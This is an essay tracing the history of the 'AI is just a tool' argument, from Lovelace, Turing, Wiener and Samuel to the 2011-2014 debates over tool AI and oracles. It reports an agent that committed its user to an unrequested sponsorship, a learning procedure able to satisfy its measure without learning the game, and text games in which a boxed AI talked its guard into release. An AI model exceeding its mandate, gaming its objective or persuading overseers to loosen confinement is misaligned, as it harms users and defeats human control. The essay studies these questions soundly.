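# The history of the "it's just a tool" argument in AI risk debates

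## What people mean when they say AI is just a tool

"It's just a tool" is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence. Some warnings are about machines that act against the wishes of the people who run them. Others are about more ordinary harm, such as bad advice or a wrong payment, for which nobody is held responsible. People who give this reply mean that an AI system is something people use, like a hammer or a spreadsheet, and that people should judge it, control it and answer for it as they would any other tool. This position is the *instrument view*.

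The idea is much older than computers. *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (Crul, 2023) traces it to Aristotle, for whom a natural thing grows by a principle of its own, while an artefact gets its form and purpose from a maker. Crul finds the same thinking in companies and ministries today, where people ask what "we" can do with AI and treat the systems as neutral. Computer scientists hold the view too. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026) says that humans have goals and intentions, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". The opposite slogan is about as familiar. Harari calls AI an "alien agent" in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, and *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to a similar remark of his by saying that AI is a tool.

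Exchanges like this tend to settle nothing, because people use the phrase "just a tool" to make at least six different claims.

| Claim | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | A machine does only what its makers put into it or told it to do. | Describes |
| No-goals | A machine has no will or aims of its own, so it cannot turn against anyone. | Describes |
| Oversight | A person remains able to check, correct and stop the machine, and in practice does so. | Describes, and often predicts |
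| Design | Developers can build very capable AI as a tool instead of an agent, with most of the benefit and less of the danger. | Predicts |
| Responsibility | People, and never the machine, answer for what the machine does. | Describes and recommends |
| Restraint | People ought to keep AI a tool, even if they could make it into something else. | Recommends |

Writers often move between these kinds of claim without saying so. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is an exception. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription, and they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The "can" and the "should" need separate support. Margaryan also combines description with prescription, holding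 that machines lack forethought and intention and that AI should remain firmly under human control, a recommendation that makes sense only if humans could lose that control.

### A route planner and a booking agent

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) uses Google Maps as an example of a tool. It is part of a critique that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote of a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting.

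Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ only in what they do after calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool shows a person the result, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, while an agent carries out the action. He called a system that only displays its results *tool AI*, even if it was very capable. An *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, can look much the same from the outside. But Karnofsky complained that people who discussed oracles usually imagined an agent with its own aims, confined and made to answer questions, whereas a tool would have no such aims.

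*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent told to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase without further input from the user.

The model inside such an agent need not differ from the one inside a chatbot. A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers surround it with additional software, known as scaffolding, that connects it to a browser, a memory and other services. The process is a loop:

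1. The software gives the model the user's goal and a list of actions it can request.
2. The model puts out a request, such as a flight search for Tuesday.
3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model puts out its next request in the light of those results, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete.

If the software pauses at each request for a person's approval, the person still decides on every action. Remove the pause and the same model is working as an agent, in the sense that matters for arguments about risk: a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an outcome without a person approving each one. Textbooks use the word more loosely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition, under which anything that perceives its environment and acts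 on it is an agent, and a thermostat would probably pass. (Engineers also say "tools" for the browsers and payment services that an agent uses, which has nothing to do with the instrument view.)

### Written rules and learned parameters

A second distinction applies to both tools and agents. In a programmed system, people write the rules. The programmer of a simple route planner might define a route's score as its expected minutes plus five for every toll, and the computer then calculates each route's score and lists the lowest first. If the planner sends a driver the long way round, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code or piece of data.

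A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's weights, or parameters. The developers run an example through the network, say a sentence with the next word hidden, and compare the output with the right answer. The size of the error is a single number, the loss. An algorithm then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

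new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

For a large model, this process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further by rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they don't, again by adjusting weights according to a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting model as working "from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions".

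People still write much of a learned system, including the layout of the network, the training procedure and the filters around the finished model. But nobody writes the rule that leads from a particular request to a particular reply, so when the system goes wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The score used in training also differs from what the developers want. If they reward a booking agent for completed bookings, training strengthens whatever behavior leads to them, which could include overlooking the customer's spending limit.

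Learning does not make a system an agent. A route planner that has learned to predict traffic may still only display routes, while a hand-written script can buy a ticket every Monday without anyone approving the purchase.

### What would count against each claim

The claim that AI only does what it is told is most plausible for a planner that follows rules written by programmers. Those rules can have results the programmers didn't foresee, but people can at least read them. Behaviour that no maker wrote and no user requested would be evidence against the claim. A defender could reply that a learned system still only does arithmetic on its weights. That is true, but it is equally true of anything a computer could do, including things its owner would hate, so it isn't reassuring.

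Yao cites a *New York Times* report of March 2026 that shows how hard the claim can be to apply. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Nobody had told the agent to buy a sponsorship, but the request was broad, and Yao accepts that a broad request can leave it debatable what the user has permitted.

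The claim that AI has no goals can mean that machines have no desires or inner life, which seems to be what Shneiderman has in mind, or that they do not steer towards outcomes of their own. Only the second meaning bears much on danger, since a system with no inner life that kept working around attempts to stop it would be just as hard to stop. Evidence against this second claim would be a system that pursues an outcome nobody assigned and adapts when conditions change. The forum post *AGI isn’t just a technology* treats this as the main point in dispute about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI as broadly capable as a person. The post suggests that people who say "technology" or "tool" are probably not picturing a system that picks its own subgoals, such as preventing human interference. A commenter answered that language models "react to stimuli, then go silent again".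 At the time, AutoGPT, an early attempt at an agent, had just failed its first public trials. Running a model in a loop keeps it active but does not by itself give it goals. The planner has no goal about which road the driver takes. The booking agent does have a goal, which came from the user, but it is unclear whether training has added any others.

Oversight requires people to be able to check what a system does, and to actually check it. A driver can check the planner's route before acting on it, because nothing happens until the driver turns the wheel. A driver who follows the line on the screen without looking up is still able to check the route but isn't doing so. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds early evidence that reliance on AI encourages it. Heyneman was less able to oversee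 the booking agent in the first place, because Heyneman was asleep while it worked.

The design claim rests on uncertain assumptions about engineering and demand. It would fail if most of the value of capable AI came from acting, so that customers left a planner that never books anything for one that does. It would also fail if a system could do serious damage merely through which options it displayed, or if turning a tool into an agent were so easy that building the tool added little safety. The loop described above suggests that the conversion can be quite easy.

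As a description, the responsibility claim would be false if a legal system let people sue the machine itself, or if harms occurred for which no person could fairly be held responsible. As a recommendation, its merit depends on what happens when people follow it. For both the planner and the booking agent, it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the traveller, the travel firm or the developer is responsible.

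The restraint claim is about what people should let AI do, so observing how machines behave can't refute it. In travel booking, for example, it means that software should propose the itinerary and a person should make the booking, even once the software books more reliably than the person does. People can argue against restraint by citing the benefits they would forgo, the difficulty of enforcing it, or any interests the machine itself may have. One commenter on the forum post objects that the word "tool" objectifies something that may be conscious.

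### Accepting some claims and rejecting others

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others without contradiction. In *Just a metatool?*, Dron denies that generative AI is a tool. Dron defines a tool as something a person does something with in order to act on something else. A dish sponge fits this definition, but a dishwasher doesn't because the machine manages the washing. By the same test, the prompt is the tool, not the chatbot. But Dron accepts the claim that AI has no goals of its own, writing that these systems "act with their users' intentions, not their own".

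Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, takes nearly the opposite view. In a reply that Shneiderman published, Shah agrees that "just a tool" correctly describes the machine, but adds that it "may understate the practical stakes". Unlike a hammer, AI can change what its users believe they know. Someone who holds Shah's view can agree that the machine has no aims and still doubt that people keep a proper check on it.

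Other people use the word "tool" to demand that AI be built as one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that increasingly agentic AI could bring deception and an irreversible loss of human control, so it recommends tool AI over agents. It cites the "scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that would explain the world without acting on it. The paper accepts the design and restraint claims on the grounds that the no-goals and oversight claims cannot be trusted to hold for agents. Quoting it as saying that AI is only a tool, and therefore safe, would reverse its argument.

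### The user's tool and the company's product

In law, calling AI a tool matters because it affects who is held responsible for harm. Yao describes two common arguments, one that the system is merely a tool carrying out a human will, so the person who gave the instruction is responsible, and another that its output is a product, so the company that built it is. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe the facts that favor each side. They expect courts to look to the user when the user closely controls the output, so someone who drafts a faulty contract with ChatGPT is in roughly the same position as someone who drafts one with a word processor. When a system works without human direction on a narrow task, such as medical diagnosis, attention shifts to the harm its manufacturer could foresee.

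A tool can also be a product, though. If a hammer's head flies off because of a manufacturing fault, the maker may have to pay under *product liability*, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by their defective products, in some forms without proof of carelessness. Yao still applies the rules on defects and missing warnings to what the paper calls pure tool use. So a company that calls its system just a tool is suggesting that people look at the user first, but the description doesn't free the company from liability.

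Calling a system a tool also leaves open whose tool it is. Dron argues that Amazon's search serves mainly to push goods that Amazon wants to sell: "If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's, not ours." A route planner that favoured roads past paying restaurants would raise the same question.

Agents make it harder to blame either the user or the developer. When an agent books a holiday, the traveller has chosen the destination but none of the steps, and the developer has built the ability to book but did not foresee this booking. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that the developer is a third party to every errand, because it defines what the agent can do and its instructions run in the background of the user's request. Mukherjee and Chang describe two ways the law can then go wrong. One is the *responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for cases in which neither maker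 nor user can properly answer for what a learning machine did. The other is Madeleine Elish's *moral crumple zone*, in which the blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control. Calling a booking agent the traveller's tool makes the second outcome more likely.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Historical texts show what earlier writers meant by a machine that only obeys, and whether the machines of their day already caused them trouble, but they cannot establish how a learned system behaves. Experiments on trained models test that more directly. They are the main evidence on obedience and goals because researchers know what instructions they gave and can watch for departures. However, a laboratory set-up may provoke behaviour that is rare in ordinary use. The oversight claim is partly about practice, so records of deployed systems are better evidence on it than experiments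 are. The design claim depends more on theoretical argument, and on what developers build and customers buy.

Public statements show who makes which claim and for what purpose, and surveys can measure how the word "tool" changes people's judgements of blame, but neither can establish what an AI system is. Court decisions and statutes settle the responsibility claim legally within each jurisdiction, though whether the result is fair depends partly on the evidence about control. All of this bears indirectly on the restraint claim. That claim becomes much harder to defend if the design claim fails, because keeping AI a tool would then mean giving up most of the benefit.

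## Early texts: can a machine do more than it was told?

People who say that a machine does only what it was told are usually repeating a version of a remark by Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of a French account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. In one of the long notes she added, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

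Later versions of Lovelace's remark tend to add the word "only". Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of universal computers, pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her sentence does not contain it. Adding the word turns the second half of her remark, which is about how much the Engine can do, into a limit on machines in general. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew and had not ruled out one that learns. He thought the Engine itself might have been able to learn, because it was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned, if such a machine was possible.

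### Turing's two replies

Turing considered a version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He would do a calculation in a hurry, assume that two voltages were the same, and find out from the experiment that they weren't. He argued that people who think a machine can't surprise its maker wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. Although the computer followed its instructions at every step, he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

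Lovelace, however, was writing about originality, which is different from surprise. Whether an output surprises people depends on what they already knew. A route planner's detour may surprise a visitor but not a taxi driver, although the planner did the same thing for both. Original work doesn't always surprise people, either. Turing expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised, and he replied only that the same would be true if the source were a book or another person. In a BBC broadcast the next year, he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led to an interesting result that nobody had anticipated, a criterion that still depends largely on what the programmers foresaw.

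So I don't think the first reply refutes Lovelace. That reply matters more for safety than for creativity, because unforeseen damage harms a machine's owner just as much when the machine has done nothing original.

Some people think a computer's lack of originality is a good thing. In *The American Scholar*'s "No Ghost in the Machine", Halpern argues that a computer is valuable because it can't think, which lets it preserve our thoughts "in executable form". This describes a payroll program well, since somebody thought of every rule in it. It fits less well when nobody thought of the rules, which was the subject of Turing's other reply.

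Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

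Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rule for learning stays fixed while the rules that learning produces are temporary, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. A defender of the claim that machines only do what they are told can therefore cite the fixed rule, which a person wrote, and a critic can cite the temporary ones, which nobody wrote. Turing had little evidence to add, since he had taught only one child machine a few things, by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

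### Wiener's case against the popular belief

By the end of the 1950s, a machine had learned well enough to beat the person who programmed it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He observed that people inferred from this that a machine must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy. In this report's terms, they derived the oversight claim from the obedience claim. They had used this reasoning to dismiss the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate people. Wiener rejected the whole attitude.

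Wiener's first argument was about learning. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and makes the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning machine periodically works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost, and continues with those weights. Wiener reported that in checkers such machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that they escape the programmer's "completely effective control".

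Losing a board game to a machine doesn't mean the programmer had lost control of it, since the programmer could still have switched it off between moves.

Wiener's argument about time is better. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But if understanding it takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly. Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, a working off switch is of little use if the operator can't tell when to press it.

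He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machine does exactly what the owner asked and doesn't need to learn anything. The example is slightly odd for an argument about speed, since six months is long enough to notice the surplus. The owner could have checked and didn't, so the example undermines the part of the oversight claim about what people do in practice.

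Wiener expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

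The problem extends beyond war. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, Wiener explained that a learning machine needs a clear, objective measure of success. Checkers has one, since it is easy to tell who won. Most of what people want from a factory or an army has no such measure, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute, and the machine then gets better at the substitute. Wiener liked to make this point by retelling stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In his 1960 article, Wiener warned that people who use a machine they can't interrupt should make sure its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

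Here Wiener accepted the obedience claim, at least for the sake of argument. The factory and the wish both cause harm because they do what somebody told them to do. He therefore argued in the article both that learning machines do things nobody told them to do and that machines can be disastrous even when they do only what they were told. If the second argument is right, the obedience claim could be true and still not be reassuring.

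Wiener also thought there was a contradiction in what people want from machines. They want a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must have dominated their duller Roman masters. I find this the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had interests of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener didn't show that a machine acquires any by becoming cleverer. A milder version of the argument works even if the machine has no will of its own. If an assistant understands the work much better than its master does, the master can't really check its advice and in practice will tend to follow it.

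Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least". Even so, a later reader on the forum LessWrong was struck by how much of his article overlaps with the site's discussions of AI risk (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*).

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who created the machine that Wiener relied on, rejected Wiener's interpretation of it. His refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's,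 or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This passage clearly states the obedience and no-goals claims together, and its argument depends on the phrase about subsidiary intentions. Suppose the owner of the bottle factory intends maximum output. Running the line all night and filling the warehouse are then subsidiary intentions, derived from the owner's by the owner's own rules. Samuel could call them the owner's intentions even though the owner never thought of them and would have forbidden them if asked. Wiener's factory is therefore not a counterexample to Samuel's claim. But on this definition the claim is no longer reassuring, because an intention can derive from a person's instructions without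 that person having approved it.

Samuel kept to his view. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his reasons to *Fortune* magazine. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines, but insisted that none of this could happen until people had shown the machines how to proceed. He argued that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people would necessarily stay on top.

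### The checkers program

Samuel's program is small enough to test these statements against. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a paper of 1959, described how it chose a move. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Each score was a weighted sum:

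score = fixed weight × piece advantage + w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w₁₆ × f₁₆

Each *f* is a feature of the board, such as how much more freedom to move one side has than the other, and each *w* is the weight the program gives it. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve, and set the weights itself, including whether a feature counted for or against a position.

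A simplified example shows how a change of weights changes behaviour. In *God and Golem*, Wiener mentioned two possible settings for the relative importance of command of the board, mobility and number of pieces: 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2. Suppose that learning has taken a program from the first setting to the second, and that it must choose between two moves with these made-up features:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 9, 4, 4 | Score at 10, 3, 2 |
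|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Move B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 17 |

Before learning, the program plays B. Afterwards it plays A and gives up the chance to be ahead on pieces. Nobody wrote an instruction to prefer A. (Samuel's program never altered the weight on pieces, but it could have reached the same result by raising the others, since 10, 3 and 2 are in the same ratio as 20, 6 and 4.)

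The weights changed in the following way. After each move, the program compared the score it had given to its previous position with a later score, obtained by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the first one had been too pessimistic, and the features that had counted in the position's favour deserved more weight. If it was lower, they deserved less. The program kept a running figure for each feature, a correlation, for how often that feature had pointed in the direction of the error:

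new correlation = old correlation + (±1 − old correlation) ÷ N

The sign is plus when the feature pointed the right way and minus when it didn't. *N* began at 16 and grew with experience, which made later changes smaller. A correlation of 0.50 would rise to about 0.53 after one success and fall to about 0.41 after one failure. The program then gave the feature with the strongest correlation the maximum weight and scaled the others down by powers of two.

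Samuel had the program play against a copy of itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to keep it from getting stuck in one way of playing. In the first 28 games, Alpha replaced 29 features. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two dropped out of the top group and came back with their signs reversed, so that what had once raised a position's score now lowered it. The program played extremely poorly at the start, but by the end people called it a better-than-average player. Samuel revised the procedure, and in a second series the learning was much steadier. He reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours.

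### What each man could claim

Samuel could say that he had written everything that mattered: the list of features, the procedure for changing the weights, and the aim. When the learning went wrong, he could restore an earlier state. He also told Burck that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Its wins didn't depend on knowing anything that a person couldn't know.

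Wiener answered part of this in *God and Golem*. He granted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer had foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble winning. This doesn't quite follow, because a pocket calculator beats its designer at multiplication even though the designer foresaw all of its habits. (Wiener also wrote that Samuel had learned to beat the program again with some practice, while Burck wrote in 1964 that it consistently beat Samuel.) The record of the weights is better evidence for Wiener than the defeats are. Samuel couldn't have put in the final weights himself, because he didn't know what they should be.

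Samuel's 1959 paper is difficult to reconcile with his later principle that people must first understand a skill better than the machine will. In the paper, he wrote that no one seemed to know enough about checkers to define a proper set of features, so he supplied a large and redundant list in the hope of covering everything. He had been unable to define some of the ideas that expert players use, and had found some of his features "more or less by accident". He hoped that learning would eventually remove the need to specify methods of solution in minute detail, so that people could get a machine to do something without knowing how to order it to do so.

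Samuel's case is strongest on the program's goal. The program worked out the weights for everything except piece advantage, which Samuel fixed himself because it helped to define the task. If he had reversed its sign, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the object is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at giving them away. So the program did not choose its goal, and practice would not have changed it. Wiener could have used the same fact, because a programmer who enters the wrong sign gets a machine that pursues the wrong goal with growing skill.

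One of the paper's footnotes gives an even better example for Wiener. The program learned by making its present scores agree with its later ones. Samuel realised that it could in theory do this perfectly while learning nothing about checkers, by relying on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage in its scoring. Without that fix, the learning procedure could have satisfied its measure of success without doing what the measure was for, even though the program had no will and no contact with anything outside a board game. Samuel's ability to foresee the flaw and fix it also supports the case for oversight, at least for a program with 38 features and a maker who understood all of them.

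Much of the disagreement was over what it means to "put in" a behaviour. If it is enough to write the procedure that leads to the behaviour, Samuel was right, but this is not reassuring, because any working computer obeys its makers in that sense. If someone must have had the behaviour in mind, he was wrong, because his own program had already behaved in ways nobody had in mind.

In 1959 Samuel distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use. The other, which he chose, was to design a highly organised program to learn a few specific things. Today's large learned systems are much closer to the first kind, and they have no equivalent of the list of 38 named features that an engineer could read in Samuel's program.

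Samuel did acknowledge to Burck that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost more than a quintillion dollars. The article's own figures, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give about $10 billion. Samuel's reassurance in 1964 therefore rested partly on a forecast about engineering, which is much less secure than the principle that nothing comes out that has not gone in.

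### Samuel looks back

Samuel returned to the argument long after Wiener's death in 1964. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a computer file dated 3 March 1981, comments on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952. Samuel found the paper level-headed, unlike Wiener's later work. In it, Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will and purpose" but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

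The 1952 quotation is less embarrassing for Wiener than Samuel suggests. The bottle factory and the war machine that wins on points are both material embodiments of their owners' stupidity. Neither needs an independent will, and most of the 1960 article could stand without one. Between 1952 and 1960, Wiener mainly changed his estimate of how capable machines would become. Samuel himself says that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and that he hadn't foreseen the gains in speed and complexity, up to chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. If Wiener was calm because he expected machines to stay simple, those gains are a reason to be less calm.

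By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken control of anything, which is decent evidence that ordinary programmed computers were safe enough to use. It is not much evidence that fears of learning machines were unjustified. As Samuel himself observed, people were using computers mainly to store and process information. Nobody had put learning machines in charge of factories or wars, so Wiener's warning about them had not really been tested.

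### Are people programmed too?

Samuel had offered his opponents a choice between magic and the view that people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, accepted the second. They argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. As Burck described their view, genes program people at birth, and everything after that depends on how they absorb experience. In 1960, Simon had agreed with the slogan that computers can do only what people program them to do. He called it obviously true but denied that it supported the conclusions people drew from it. If a person's inborn program allows learning and creation, a computer's might too.

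I think this reply works against using the obedience claim to set a limit on what machines can achieve, but it doesn't show that the comparison fits any particular machine yet. Newell and Simon suggested a test for creativity: a program that draws on a rich environment, bases each step on what it has found, and rewrites itself from experience may at some point produce "effective surprise", even in its creator, and we would then have to call it creative or change the definition. Critics answered that this left out human motivation. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, who surveyed attitudes to intelligent machines in the same years, preferred to treat intelligence as a continuum that includes both people and machines, so that the question becomes how intelligent a machine is.

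The psychologist Ulric Neisser agreed with Samuel that computers lacked human motives, but he saw danger in this where Samuel saw reassurance. Human thinking, he told Burck, grows over a lifetime, is bound up with emotion, and serves many motives at once, while a computer is single-minded about the problem it has been given. "If machines really thought as men do," he explained, people would have no more reason to fear them than to fear each other. He thought the lack of motives mattered little in technical work, where success is easy to define, but a great deal if people used computers for military, moral or government decisions, because a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in circumstances that no one expected.

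David Johnson and Arthur Kobler worried instead about the people using computers. They argued in *Science* that the computer's neat, decisive answers encourage users to skip value judgments and avoid responsibility. Planners might choose a highway's route by computing physical factors alone and overlook how ugly the result would be. Military systems might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything. Burck thought the warnings one-sided but not foolish. His main reply was that a business that handed its judgment over to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. This is reasonable if the machine's judgment is bad, but if it is usually better than the manager's, competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions.

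In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered machines that design better machines. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass people at every intellectual activity, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not say how to ensure that docility, which Samuel had taken for granted when he described a similar future to *Fortune* the year before.

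### From what machines are to what people should build

By the 1970s some critics of AI were asking what machines should do, rather than what they could do. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) begins by arguing that a tool is never just an instrument, because it changes how its users see the world and what they think is possible. It also describes large programs that many people had patched together over the years until nobody understood them any more. Wiener's worry that people would understand a machine too late thus applied even to systems that don't learn. Weizenbaum's main conclusion was that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, especially those that call for wisdom or compassion,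 whether or not computers can do them. This is an early form of the restraint claim, and it doesn't depend on who was right in the dispute about checkers.

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes took up the design question in a more practical setting in 1997, when they debated the future of software at two conferences on how people use computers. Shneiderman, who still holds that a computer is just a tool or a "supertool", defended direct manipulation, in which users act on objects they can see, for example by dragging a file into a folder. They see the result at once and can undo it. He argued that this leaves users in control of what happens and responsible for it. Maes, who was building software agents at MIT, replied that people had too many tasks and too much information to handle everything by hand. She expected them to want programs that learned their habits and acted for them, such as by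 filtering mail or looking for things to buy, alongside the software they operated directly.

Shneiderman worried that people would lose track of what an agent was doing in their name, while Maes worried that people could not keep up without agents. They were not arguing about whether a machine could have a will. The programs they discussed might mishandle someone's email, and a wrong choice would do little harm.

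## The online debate of 2011 to 2014 over "tool AI"

Shneiderman and Maes argued about software agents in 1997, and the worst outcome they considered was mishandled email. About fifteen years later, people at two American non-profits had much the same argument about machines that might far exceed human intelligence. Some of them thought the wrong design could kill everyone.

The two organisations were GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007, and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected an advanced AI to maximise a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. He argued that the things people value are a small part of what is possible, so a powerful enough machine following almost any such rule would create a world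 without them. The institute therefore wanted to work out a theory of safe goals, which it called "Friendliness", before anyone built such a machine.

Donors kept asking GiveWell about the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he doubted the institute's approach, and by 2012 one of his main reasons concerned "tool" AI. Samuel had argued that machines are no threat because they have no will. Karnofsky, by contrast, granted that people could build a machine that pursued a goal with ruinous results for everyone, and proposed that they build something else. This is the design claim, and it is compatible with most of what Wiener wrote.

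### Oracles before tools

People who worried about AI had for years discussed a similar idea, the "oracle", which they mostly pictured as a dangerous machine in confinement. In 2002, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky offered to play a boxed AI in a text chat, and twice persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. He kept the transcripts secret, so the games are weak evidence of anything except that confinement by a human guard can fail.

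In a 2008 blog post, "Dreams of Friendliness", Yudkowsky responded to the suggestion that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals. He argued that it would need them to decide how to think: what to find out, which of a vast number of possible answers to pick, and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, quoted this passage and found it vague. He noticed that a few commenters on the post, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, seemed to be thinking of something more like ordinary software, but the discussion had ended unresolved.

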